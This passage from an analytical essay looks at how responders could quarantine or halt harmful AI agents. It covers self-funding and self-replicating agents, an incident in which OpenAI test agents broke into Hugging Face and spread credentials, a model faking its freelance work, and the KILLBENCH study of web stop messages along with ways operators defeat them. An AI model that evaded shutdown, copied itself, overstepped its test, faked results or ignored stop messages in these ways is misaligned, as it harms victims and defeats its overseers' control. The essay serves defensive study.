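Removing skills from the registry does not appear to have affected copies that people had already installed. ClawHub's installer copies a skill's files to the user's machine, where the agent can use them without contacting the registry. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* documentation describes removal as a command that the user runs locally. The software will not install or update to a release that ClawHub has blocked, and users can check an installed skill against the registry, but the documentation mentions no way for ClawHub to delete or disable an installed copy.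 OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes blocked listings only as unavailable on "public install surfaces". ClawHub may have an undocumented way to remove installed copies, but there is no sign that it used one.

Deleting the installed skill may not be enough either. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes early skills that set up a scheduled task on the user's computer. The task kept the computer in contact with the attackers' server after the user removed the skill. A server from these campaigns was still active more than three months after researchers first exposed it.

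Some attackers could remotely control installed copies of their skills, which ClawHub apparently could not do. A financial-advice skill called money-radar fetched a list of products from its publisher's website every time it ran. The publisher earned commission through the product links and could change the recommendations on every user's machine by editing one file. The website's host could have cut off all the installed copies from that file at once, much as the carriers cut off McColo's botnets.

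New users could also still get skills that ClawHub had removed. OpenClaw kept a public copy of the registry on GitHub, and OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* found in February that deleted skills remained there. Anyone who copied the whole collection got them too.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) tracks malicious modules for the programming language Go, whose users usually download code through a service that keeps its own copies. The service still supplied some modules after their source disappeared from GitHub. At least 1,577 module versions had reached the service before their source disappeared.

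### What each target had to replace

The cases differ mainly in what the target still needed from others and how soon it could get that elsewhere.

| Target | What others refused | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts on blocked Fediverse servers | Readers on one other server | Readers on the remaining servers | About a fifth fewer posts |
| Kiwi Farms | Protection from attacks, domains and network routes | Other companies, then the owner's own | About 15 days offline, then half the activity |
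| Banned Reddit communities | A place to meet | Their own websites | Less activity, and one community became more extreme |
| Botnets controlled from McColo | Contact between the controllers and their machines | New controllers elsewhere | Much less spam for three to four months |
| Malicious skills on ClawHub | A listing where new users would find them | New names, new accounts and copies of the registry | Few of the known skills still listed, but installed copies remained |

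The botnets took longer to recover than Kiwi Farms, even though hosting was probably no harder to buy in 2008 than in 2022. The spammers had lost contact with their own machines and presumably had to regain it or infect new ones. They also had little time to prepare, whereas the operators of Kiwi Farms had kept copies of their data and the moderators of r/The_Donald had built their new site before they lost the old one. Warning targets first is fairer because some may be innocent, but it also gives guilty ones time to arrange a substitute.

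An agent's operator could prepare more thoroughly than any of these people. Copying a program and its memory to a second host takes minutes, and the agent could switch to it without waiting for instructions. Readers are harder to replace. Kiwi Farms lost most of its casual users even though every old post was back online. An agent that spreads false stories might lose readers too, but one that breaks into computers doesn't need them, and a malicious skill that is already installed may keep working without its publisher.

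## Can an agent be starved into stopping?

The operators of Kiwi Farms kept it running by replacing each supplier that dropped it. An agent also depends on suppliers, unless its operator owns both the model that chooses its next action and the machine it runs on. If the operator lacks either one and every supplier of it refuses, the agent cannot run, and the quarantine has halted it.

### Refusing the model

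Most agents work in a loop: a program sends the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, the model returns the next action, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. If the model provider refuses a request, the program gets an error message instead of an action. The agent can't choose new actions, but the program is still running. Scripts it started earlier continue, orders it has placed still stand, and it may repeat its request every few minutes. If access returns a week later, it can resume the task. Losing a rented model is therefore close to a halt only if the agent has no other model and somebody deals with whatever it left running.

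Another model may be easy to find. MJ Rathbun's operator was already switching between several providers. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent may not even need a bank card to change models, because services such as OpenRouter, which offers access to AI models through a single interface, accept cryptocurrency. An agent that runs an open-weight model on its operator's own machine has no provider that could refuse it.

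Inside a company, the refusal usually happens at a gateway between the agents and the models, as with MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch". MuleSoft tells administrators that quarantine "stops the agent from acting", though the label on the button that reverses it, "Restore Model Access", is more accurate. The claim is roughly true if the agent has no other route to a model, but administrators must apply the policy to each gateway separately, and a blocked agent can still use any gateway they have missed.

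Press reports disagree about whether CrowdStrike's "AI Kill Switch" goes further and ends the agent's process, because the company's announcement contains both versions. In the announcement, published on 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike first promises to terminate an agent where it runs, but later writes in the list of functions that the software stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". At launch, the product could cut an agent off from its model and from the company network, but could not yet end its process on the machine. It could also stop the agent from launching again on selected machines, which helps only after somebody has ended the process by other means. CrowdStrike advises customers in the same announcement to base their purchases on features already available.

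In a companion release, CrowdStrike (2026) warns that tools which only watch the network "go blind" when an agent runs a local model. The company has a commercial reason to say this, since it sells software that runs on the machine itself, but it is right that a gateway can block only the requests that pass through it. Terminating the agent on its own machine would work whichever model it used, but would require CrowdStrike's software there, and in a decentralized network the operator of a harmful agent decides what to install.

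### Agents that pay their own bills

An agent with a determined sponsor is hard to starve because the sponsor can keep paying its bills, but responders may be able to find the sponsor and have the agent switched off. A self-sovereign agent, as Qu and colleagues call it, earns the money that keeps it running. There may be no sponsor to find, but the agent is easier to starve because it depends on its customers and suppliers.

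Qu and colleagues define such an agent as one that works without human oversight, obtains its own resources, adapts when conditions change, and can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages, and they describe four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing power from a sponsor | Ending its process or revoking its credentials |
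| 2. Self-funded | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down its host, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and move its keys, instructions and memory to them | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own strategies, tools and code, and test the changes | The same as at level 3, but the agent adapts to each countermeasure |

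An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The five costs are running the model (inference), outside tools, computing and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts that the agent has to repeat. A quarantine affects both sides of the condition. Revenue falls when customers refuse to deal with the agent, and costs rise when its cheapest supplier refuses and it must use a more expensive one.

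The condition does not include savings. An agent that loses money every day can keep running on its reserves for a while, and an agent without reserves can go broke after a bad week even if it is profitable on average.

Level 3 has a condition of its own:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which the agent starts new copies, and λ_takedown is the rate at which others remove them. If λ_spawn is higher, the agent survives as a population even though individual copies keep disappearing.

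### How long starvation takes

Suppose that an agent has $2,000 in reserve and costs $24 a day to run. (The figures in this example are illustrative, but the cost is realistic for a cheap agent. Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour.) A quarantine cuts the agent's revenue to $4 a day, so it loses $20 a day. If S is the reserve, C the daily cost and R the daily revenue, the money lasts

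T = S / (C − R) = 2,000 / (24 − 4) = 100 days

The next table shows what happens if responders do more, or if the agent economizes.

| Situation | Reserve | Cost per day | Revenue per day | Days until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers refuse | $2,000 | $24 | $4 | 100 |
| All customers refuse | $2,000 | $24 | $0 | 83 |
| Most customers refuse, and so do the cheaper suppliers | $2,000 | $48 | $4 | 45 |
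| Most customers refuse, and somebody freezes 90 percent of the reserve | $200 | $24 | $4 | 10 |
| Most customers refuse, and the agent halves its costs | $2,000 | $12 | $4 | 250 |

Persuading the last customers to refuse the agent shortens its life by only 17 days, while freezing most of its savings shortens it by 90. Starvation is therefore slow unless somebody can also freeze the savings, which depends on the currency. An issuer can freeze the stablecoins it issued, but nobody can freeze ETH. An agent can also put its money out of reach by paying for a year's hosting in advance. It would then keep its machine after losing its savings, unless the host ended the contract.

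The last row is the most difficult case for responders. An agent that works half as much may do less harm each day, but it lasts two and a half times as long. If it cuts its costs to $4 a day, it never runs out of money.

Now suppose, again for illustration, that there are 100 copies of an agent. Each copy produces new ones at a rate of 0.20 a day, and others remove copies at a rate of 0.15 a day. The population grows by about 5 percent a day and doubles every two weeks. Then a quarantine makes it harder to pay for new machines, and the copying rate falls to 0.10. The expected number of copies after t days is

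N(t) = 100 × e^((0.10 − 0.15)t)

which falls below one when t = ln(100)/0.05, or about 92 days. Until then, on average, the shrinking population still produces about 200 new copies.

The expected number can be misleading near the end, because the actual number of copies is always whole. If copies survive or disappear independently, there is a 29 percent chance that at least one is still running after 92 days. That chance falls to 5 percent after about 130 days. Stopping early would be a mistake, since one surviving copy could start a new population. If the copying rate went back up to 0.20, the expected number would return to 100 in another 92 days.

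The effects of takedowns and refusals add up, because how fast the population shrinks depends on the removal rate minus the copying rate. If the quarantine stopped copying altogether, the expected number of copies would fall below one in 31 days instead of 92. If copying continued at 0.10 a day but hosts removed copies twice as fast, at 0.30 a day, it would take 23 days. Each removal halts one copy, so starving a population in practice means halting copies one by one while making them harder to replace.

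How easily an agent can be starved also depends on how its copies share their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy has its own wallet, all copies share one with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of its surplus to the developer. A shared wallet is the easiest to attack, because one freeze could leave all 100 copies without money, and the developer could do the same by withdrawing the funds. With separate wallets, responders would have to find all 100. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, since most people who build such agents will want to profit from them.

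### Can an agent earn enough?

Qu and colleagues regard self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility but accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. The main obstacle they describe is money. As evidence, they cite the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard.

That figure is out of date. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the index as 240 real projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

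The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 percent for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report. The 15.8 percent figure corresponds to 38 of all 240 projects, so the Center presumably finished the other 22 later.

An agent can complete a project without making a profit on it, but the published numbers allow a rough check of the self-funding condition. The 240 projects are worth $143,991, an average of about $600 each. If an agent succeeded equally often on low-paying and high-paying projects, its average income per attempt would be its success rate times $600. The Chinese report also gives the maximum the evaluators let each agent spend on a project.

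| Model | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |

An agent that always spent up to its limit would therefore lose money with Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 and roughly break even with Opus 4.8, so the strongest model is not necessarily the most profitable. The agents may often have spent less, which would improve the result.

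A real agent could improve on these figures by accepting only the jobs it does well, but it may not know which those are. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of people, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5's success nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of its work, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model itself. A client who noticed the fake would not pay and might warn others.

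Finding work is also harder than the index suggests. The index leaves out projects that need direct contact with the client, but a freelancer has to win the job, answer questions and get paid. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar objection to this index and two others. They consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over a whole occupation.

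But models have improved since these tests, whose results appeared by July 2026. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9 percent, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 43.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.6 percent. These scores are not comparable with those on the Remote Labor Index, and nobody paid for the work, but they make it risky to assume that agents will keep failing most paid jobs.

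Direct evidence that agents earn money is mostly anecdotal. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is almost $29 a day, enough to run the $24-a-day agent above, but only if the income lasts. Felix, the OpenClaw agent that sold PDF guides, earned far more, according to its owner.

Qu and colleagues reply to the sceptics that an agent could survive by being profitable in only one narrow field, or only some of the time. They also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common such agents are, but not whether they can exist. Both points seem right, but they establish only that self-funding is possible. It matters a great deal to responders whether there are three such agents or 30,000, and the paper has no data on that. Qu and colleagues also note that agents accumulate small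 errors over long tasks, that attempts at self-improvement can break what used to work, and that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together.

Cutting off an agent's legal income may not stop it if it can turn to crime. An agent that steals money doesn't need willing customers, and one that runs on hijacked computers doesn't pay for hosting. Qu and colleagues warn that even an agent with a harmless purpose may drift towards illegal work if that pays better. A quarantine could make this more likely, because when honest customers refuse to deal with an agent, its legal income falls and illegal work pays better by comparison. Responders who cut off an agent's income should therefore expect that it may try to replace that income through crime, particularly if its instructions are simply to stay in business.

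### Renting machines and making copies

To copy itself, an agent has to rent a server, transfer its program, memory and keys, and start the program there. Qu and colleagues argue that this is feasible because each step uses ordinary tools. They do not test whether an agent can complete the whole sequence unaided, let alone keep repeating it while others remove its copies, as the persistence condition requires. Their case for level 3 is therefore weaker than their case for level 2, for which there are at least some measurements.

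An agent that rents its model is a small program that can run on almost any server, so it spreads easily, but all its copies stop reasoning if the model providers refuse to serve them. An agent that runs its own open-weight model doesn't depend on those providers, but a capable model usually needs expensive processors, so each copy costs more and fewer hosts can run it. An operator who protects an agent from refusal by model providers may therefore make it more dependent on hosts.

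Some sellers of computing power already accept cryptocurrency, according to Qu and colleagues, so an agent can rent a machine without a bank account. It is less clear whether these services are cheap, because Allen and colleagues find that decentralized AI services still need rigorous cost comparisons with centralized ones. An agent forced to move to a more expensive service would find it harder to cover its costs, even if no seller refused it.

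Hosts could slow copying without identifying a particular agent. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how software rents machines, and requiring customers in sensitive settings to prove they are human. A check that delayed each new server by a few days would lower λ_spawn for every agent on that host. It would also delay honest customers, many of whom rent machines automatically, so a host would probably lose business if its competitors did not impose the same delay.

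### Sealed machines

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. An agent can generate the keys to its wallet inside one, so that nobody else, including the person who launched it, can spend its money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a working example called Spore.fun, which launched in 2024. Its agents have their own wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay for their upkeep, and produce successors.

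Hu and Fangting cite a study of Spore.fun that recorded both survival and extinction among these agents under market pressure. Qu and colleagues consider such agents fragile because most depend on a single source of income, typically a "meme coin", a token whose value depends largely on whether people find it amusing. An agent could lose that income if a platform changed its rules or buyers lost interest. The extinctions show that an agent with a sealed wallet can still run out of money, although the market starved these agents, not an organized quarantine.

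A host can shut down a sealed agent on its own machine by cutting the power, so Hu and Fangting go too far when they write that nobody involved in running such an agent can stop it. Allen and colleagues distinguish between keeping a computation secret, protecting it from tampering and keeping it available, and a sealed processor does only the first two. After a power cut, the agent survives only if it can start again on another machine. If its keys existed only inside the first processor, it would also lose its wallet.

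Sealing makes a harmful agent harder to find. A host may be unable to tell which of its customers' programs is the agent, and so cannot refuse it without refusing others. But the same technology can produce a certificate that shows which program is running. A cautious buyer or payment service could refuse any agent that didn't provide a certificate, or whose program it didn't recognize. This would help prevent a banned agent from returning under a new name, as long as changing a few lines of code didn't make it look like a new program.

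Even if starving an agent stops it, the halt may not last. Hu and Fangting note that an agent running on decentralized infrastructure freezes when it can't pay for its next transaction and resumes when anyone sends it money, perhaps decades later. Their paper is partly fiction, built around an imaginary 2035 technical standard that requires every such agent to have a human owner and an heir, but the weakness is real. Creditors sell off an ordinary bankrupt company's assets, whereas a bankrupt agent may leave behind a complete copy of itself and a wallet address that accepts deposits from anyone, including the criminal who previously used it. To make the halt permanent, someone with access to the stored copy has to delete it, or the hosts have to keep refusing to run it after the money arrives.

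## Which harms call for a true halt, and can one be achieved?

Cutting off an agent's resources can take months to stop it, and works only if the agent needs something that others can withhold. For some harms, a quarantine is too slow or useless even if every participant honours it. Responders then have to stop the agent itself. Whether they can depends on who controls the machines it runs on and whether those machines can be found.

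### When full compliance is not enough

Even if everyone refuses to deal with a harmful agent, the harm continues if it requires nobody else's cooperation or if the agent already has what it needs. Others can remotely cancel some of what the agent has. For example, a service can make a stolen password useless by changing it. But outsiders cannot take away a copied database or a hijacked factory robot by refusing to deal with the agent.

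An agent whose next act could be catastrophic is a different problem. Responders can't be sure that their list of inputs is complete, so a quarantined agent may still find a way to act. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so each day, and that it will run out of money after 100 days. The chance that it acts before then is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent

If the act is another flour fraud that would cost a buyer 500 dollars, the expected loss is less than 50 dollars, and few people would want the police to raid a server to prevent it. But a risk of almost one in ten is far too high for an attack that shuts down hospitals, and a halt within a day would reduce that risk to 0.1 percent.

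### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack computers, and the agents searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR, a research organization that reviewed the agents' behaviour, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

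Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The dates of the first recorded action and the cut-off come from Dubach, a blogger who summarizes Hugging Face's timeline.

| July 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents in the test reach the internet |
| 9–10 | First recorded action by the agents | Agents find exposed Hugging Face credentials and share them |
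| 11–13 | Agents enter the main systems; the company cuts their access on 13 July | |
| 16 | The company discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | |
| 17 | | As a customer, OpenAI asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | A monitoring tool raises an alarm about OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 | The company confirms that it has already replaced stolen credentials | OpenAI links the two incidents and stops the test |
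| 23 | | OpenAI reports all work with the research model's family shut down |
| 25 | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 | | OpenAI finds and stops one more version from the same family |

Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its own by cutting the agents' access and replacing the credentials they had stolen. It didn't need to know whose agents they were to do this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. By then the agents had downloaded four private code repositories, and no later step could undo that.

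But Hugging Face could not stop the agents from running. OpenAI's tests continued, and on 19 July agents in those tests gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on a different model and used keys that agents in the earlier activity had left behind. Hugging Face's defences did not protect other companies either, and OpenAI later found that its agents had got into accounts or applications at other services.

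OpenAI could do much more because it controlled the machines. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six programs that the models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. They stopped the running tests, then blocked the test altogether. The version they found on 29 July handled little traffic and may have done no harm. Even so, OpenAI needed nine days to find everything it wanted to stop.

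### If nobody had known the operator

For a week after the attack, Hugging Face did not know who was operating the agents. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it could not tell which model the agents used, or whether they rented it or ran an open-weight model. It therefore had no model provider to ask for help. It did report the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

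The two companies found the connection partly by luck. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realized that both were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. A criminal would have hidden the server more carefully and would not have contacted the victim.

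Without that call, Hugging Face could have kept the agents out as long as its defences held, but someone else would have had to trace them. The agents had worked through public services, short-lived machines and an unprotected application at Modal, a hosting company. An investigator following their traffic might have reached one of these first, and shutting it down would have left the agents running.

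Not knowing the operator can also lead to a dangerous response. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) predicts an international crisis if the same agents had used a Chinese company's model. An exercise at the research organization RAND supports his concern. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four simulated meetings of senior US security officials after a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own.

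Many participants also thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent. They were pessimistic partly because, in the scenario, the agents had already spread widely before the meeting began.

### Stopping an agent from the operator's side

An operator who is willing and still in control can usually stop an agent faster than anyone else. OpenAI reportedly has a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output as little as 35 seconds after an order. But in July, OpenAI did not stop the test until 12 days after the agents reached the internet.

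OpenAI also had earlier chances to stop the agents, but a faster switch would not have helped while nobody saw a need to use it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test in which agents were using shared software for messages. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed that software, responders found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the software offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed testing on 7 July. The agents reached the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

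Stopping a model's output is also only the first step in a halt, because programs the agent has already started may keep running, as they may when a provider refuses service. OpenAI had to end six such programs separately for this reason.

Some operators will not cooperate. The operator of MJ Rathbun left the agent running for six days after it attacked Shambaugh, and the operator of the fraudulent flour seller would lose money by stopping it. Responders must then ask the host or the police.

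### Hosts and police

A host can end an agent's process or cut the power without the operator's consent. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this as relatively straightforward if the agent runs only in data centres, but says it is harder to find the right machine. The agent's network address may lead responders to an intermediary, and a sealed processor may prevent the host from seeing which customer's program is the agent.

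Police have sometimes stopped malicious software on thousands of machines by sending it a command it was built to obey. The Emotet botnet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in less than a year, according to the US Justice Department. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its control servers and used them to send infected machines a replacement file, which removed Emotet on 25 April. Germany's federal police, who arranged the update, described it as a measure under criminal procedure. Emotet was back by November because the people behind it could build new servers and infect new machines.

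In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, spyware that the department attributed to hackers working for China, from 4,258 computers in the United States. French police had gained access to a server that controlled the software, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. The FBI sent the command under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, so it did not need the owners' permission.

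The same method could halt an agent whose copies take orders from a central server. It would not work on an agent that runs its own model and accepts no outside orders, unless the police could break into each machine. The law would also limit the police, since the PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States.

### Messages that tell an agent to stop

An agent that reads web pages may follow instructions it finds there. Attackers exploit this weakness to turn agents against their users, and a website could try to use it to stop a harmful agent. The website would not need to know who runs the agent or where.

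In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a test called KILLBENCH to measure how often this works. They gave agents 550 harmful instructions, such as collecting people's contact details or scanning a shop's website for weaknesses, and disguised each one to make the model less likely to refuse. The agents worked on seven imitation websites, and the second page each agent visited contained a stop message.

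Some agents refused the task before they reached the message, and the researchers did not want to credit the message with those refusals. Their main measure is therefore

conditional halt rate = K / (1 − I)

where K is the share of all runs in which the agent stopped as soon as it saw the message, before doing any harm, and I is the share in which it had already refused. If 20 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 40 more stop at the message, the rate is 0.40 / 0.80, or 50 percent.

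The researchers compared four messages. The first was a direct order to stop, the second was a warning that cited laws against computer misuse, and the third was a string of characters that a program had optimized to make a model refuse. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from a longer search in which one model drafted messages, an agent tried to carry out a harmful task despite them, and another model judged whether the agent had stopped. The researchers then tested the 100 most promising messages on several models and kept the one that worked best overall.

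They also gave agents based on GPT-5.2 250 harmless tasks to see whether the messages would stop honest agents too. Without a message, these agents completed 78.7 percent of the tasks.

| Message | Average conditional halt rate | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct order | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimized string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

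The best single result was 98.11 percent, for AutoGuard against Grok-4.3 in an agent that could also process images. But the averages varied about fivefold between models. The effective messages also stopped most honest agents, so a shop that put one on every page would turn away many of its customers' agents. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only where an agent can do the most harm, such as on payment pages.

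An operator can make stop messages less effective by instructing agents to ignore them. With such instructions, AutoGuard's halt rate fell to 16.4 percent and the direct order's to 7.7 percent. An operator can also use a model whose safety training has been removed. AutoGuard still halted 39.5 percent of runs with such a model, but the legal warning stopped almost none. The researchers suggest that removing this training makes a model more willing to obey harmful requests from its user, but leaves it just as open to instructions in what it reads.

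Even these rates are upper limits for real websites, because every agent that reached the second page saw the message. An agent on a real website might skip that page or convert it to a form that omits the message. The researchers ran each combination only once and did not measure whether stopping the agent prevented the harm.

A stop message also fails Red Hat's requirement that no fencing device depend on the faulty machine working properly. The message works only if the agent reads it and complies, and the operator can then restart the agent. If each run had an independent 47 percent chance of stopping, the operator would need fewer than two runs on average to get past the message. The runs may not be independent, since the same agent could stop at the same page every time, but an operator who noticed this would probably change the instructions. Copies of the agent that never visit the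 page would not stop at all.

### Copies, sub-agents and what they leave behind

A halt is complete only when no copy or sub-agent is running. Suppose an agent has 20 copies and responders have a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding them all, responders would need about a 99.5 percent chance of finding each one. Their chances may be better if one copy holds a list of the others, and worse if the operator has hidden some copies.

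Sub-agents are harder to count because they need not resemble the agent that started them. One may be a small script and another a different model on a different host. When the main agent stops, a sub-agent with access to its own model may continue its last task or restart the main agent. A careful operator could require each sub-agent to check in every few minutes and stop if it gets no answer, but nobody can force a harmful agent's operator to do this.

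An agent can also leave behind material that other agents can use. In the OpenAI case, agents posted stolen credentials to a shared message board, where agents in later tests could find them. Ending the first agents would not have removed those credentials or the keys that agents on another model used on 19 July. OpenAI therefore started to rebuild the affected systems from scratch and added protections against the weaknesses the agents had used. A halt that ends every process but leaves such material in place may only delay the harm until another agent finds the material.

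### If an AI has spread around the world

The most extreme case is an AI that has copied itself across many countries and threatens people on a large scale. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could use quickly and without other countries' help: electromagnetic pulses, specialized AI and an internet shutdown. He finds none of them reliable.

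A nuclear explosion in space sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its full strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse could induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a building with metal siding and no windows reduces the strength tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has roughly 150 million square kilometres of land, so reaching even a tenth of it would take

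(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Other nuclear powers might mistake the pulses for an attack and retaliate. The pulses would also damage the power and communications systems that people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Nobody can find out in advance how well the method would work, because a realistic test would require setting off a pulse.

An internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but it would be hard to carry out and would harm everyone who depends on the network. One approach is to disable the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its main servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the directory expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

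The United States could also try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. It would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad. Cutting physical connections would be even harder. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, along with important groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private cables would remain.

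If any of these measures worked, it would "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, as Vermeer writes about withdrawing routes. An internet shutdown is therefore a quarantine of the whole world. The AI's copies would keep running wherever they had power, and people would have to find and remove them without the internet.

Vermeer considers specialized AI somewhat more promising, although nobody has built it. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A quarantine also deprives an agent of resources, but by withholding them. A hunter/killer AI would instead find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. To beat an opponent that changes its methods, a hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. The hunter's main advantage is that it could use whole data centres openly, while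 the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power.

The paper's bleak result is partly due to its scope. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better when responders know where the agent is. Stopping an agent on three known servers would require action by three hosts, with no need to consider a nuclear explosion. But his analysis shows how much harder a halt becomes once responders no longer know where the copies are.

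### What would have to be ready beforehand

Barnett and colleagues ask what governments would need in order to halt dangerous AI work, including the training of new models. They list six groups of measures, which cover where AI chips are, who makes them, what people use them for, other ways of monitoring developers, the spread of models, and research. They grade each measure by technical readiness. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that the measure needs significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists. The grades are the researchers' own preliminary estimates and don't reflect whether governments would agree to the measures.

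Several of the measures would also help to halt a single agent.

| Measure | Readiness | How it could help with a harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking shipments of AI chips | High | Shows where large models could be running |
| Restricting activity at data centres, for example with chip kill switches | High | Gives authorities a way to stop the machine |
| Limiting the release of open-weight models | High | Leaves fewer people with models that no provider can refuse |
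| Protecting model files from theft | Medium | Makes it harder to run a copy elsewhere |
| Location tracking built into chips | Low | Helps to find a machine that somebody has moved or hidden |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Low | Could reach agents outside data centres |

The measures that are ready apply mostly to data centres and to models that developers have not yet released. They help against the most capable agents, whose models usually need expensive processors. But restrictions on future releases can't recall models that people have already downloaded, and a smaller model may be good enough for fraud or harassment. For AI that has spread across personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether a shutdown is technically possible. They suggest research into last resorts, including switching off parts of the electricity grid.

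Monitoring home computers would also intrude on many people who have done nothing wrong. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments can exempt these computers, but expect this to become harder as dangerous models spread or need less computing power. They argue for controlling models before release partly because later controls would be far more invasive.

Lawmakers have mostly focused on companies and the models they run. Lee and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act, a vetoed California bill, and commitments AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 as calls for ways to stop running AI systems. They object that these policies assume kill switches work, which no experiment had shown.

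The "shutdown capability" in the AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill from July 2026, would do little against an agent that someone runs at home on an open-weight model. OpenAI can stop a model on its own servers or cut off its users, but no developer can do either once someone has downloaded the model. To stop the agent, someone would have to find the computer and either persuade its owner to shut the agent down or obtain the legal power to seize the machine.

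## How should responders choose between the two, and in what order?

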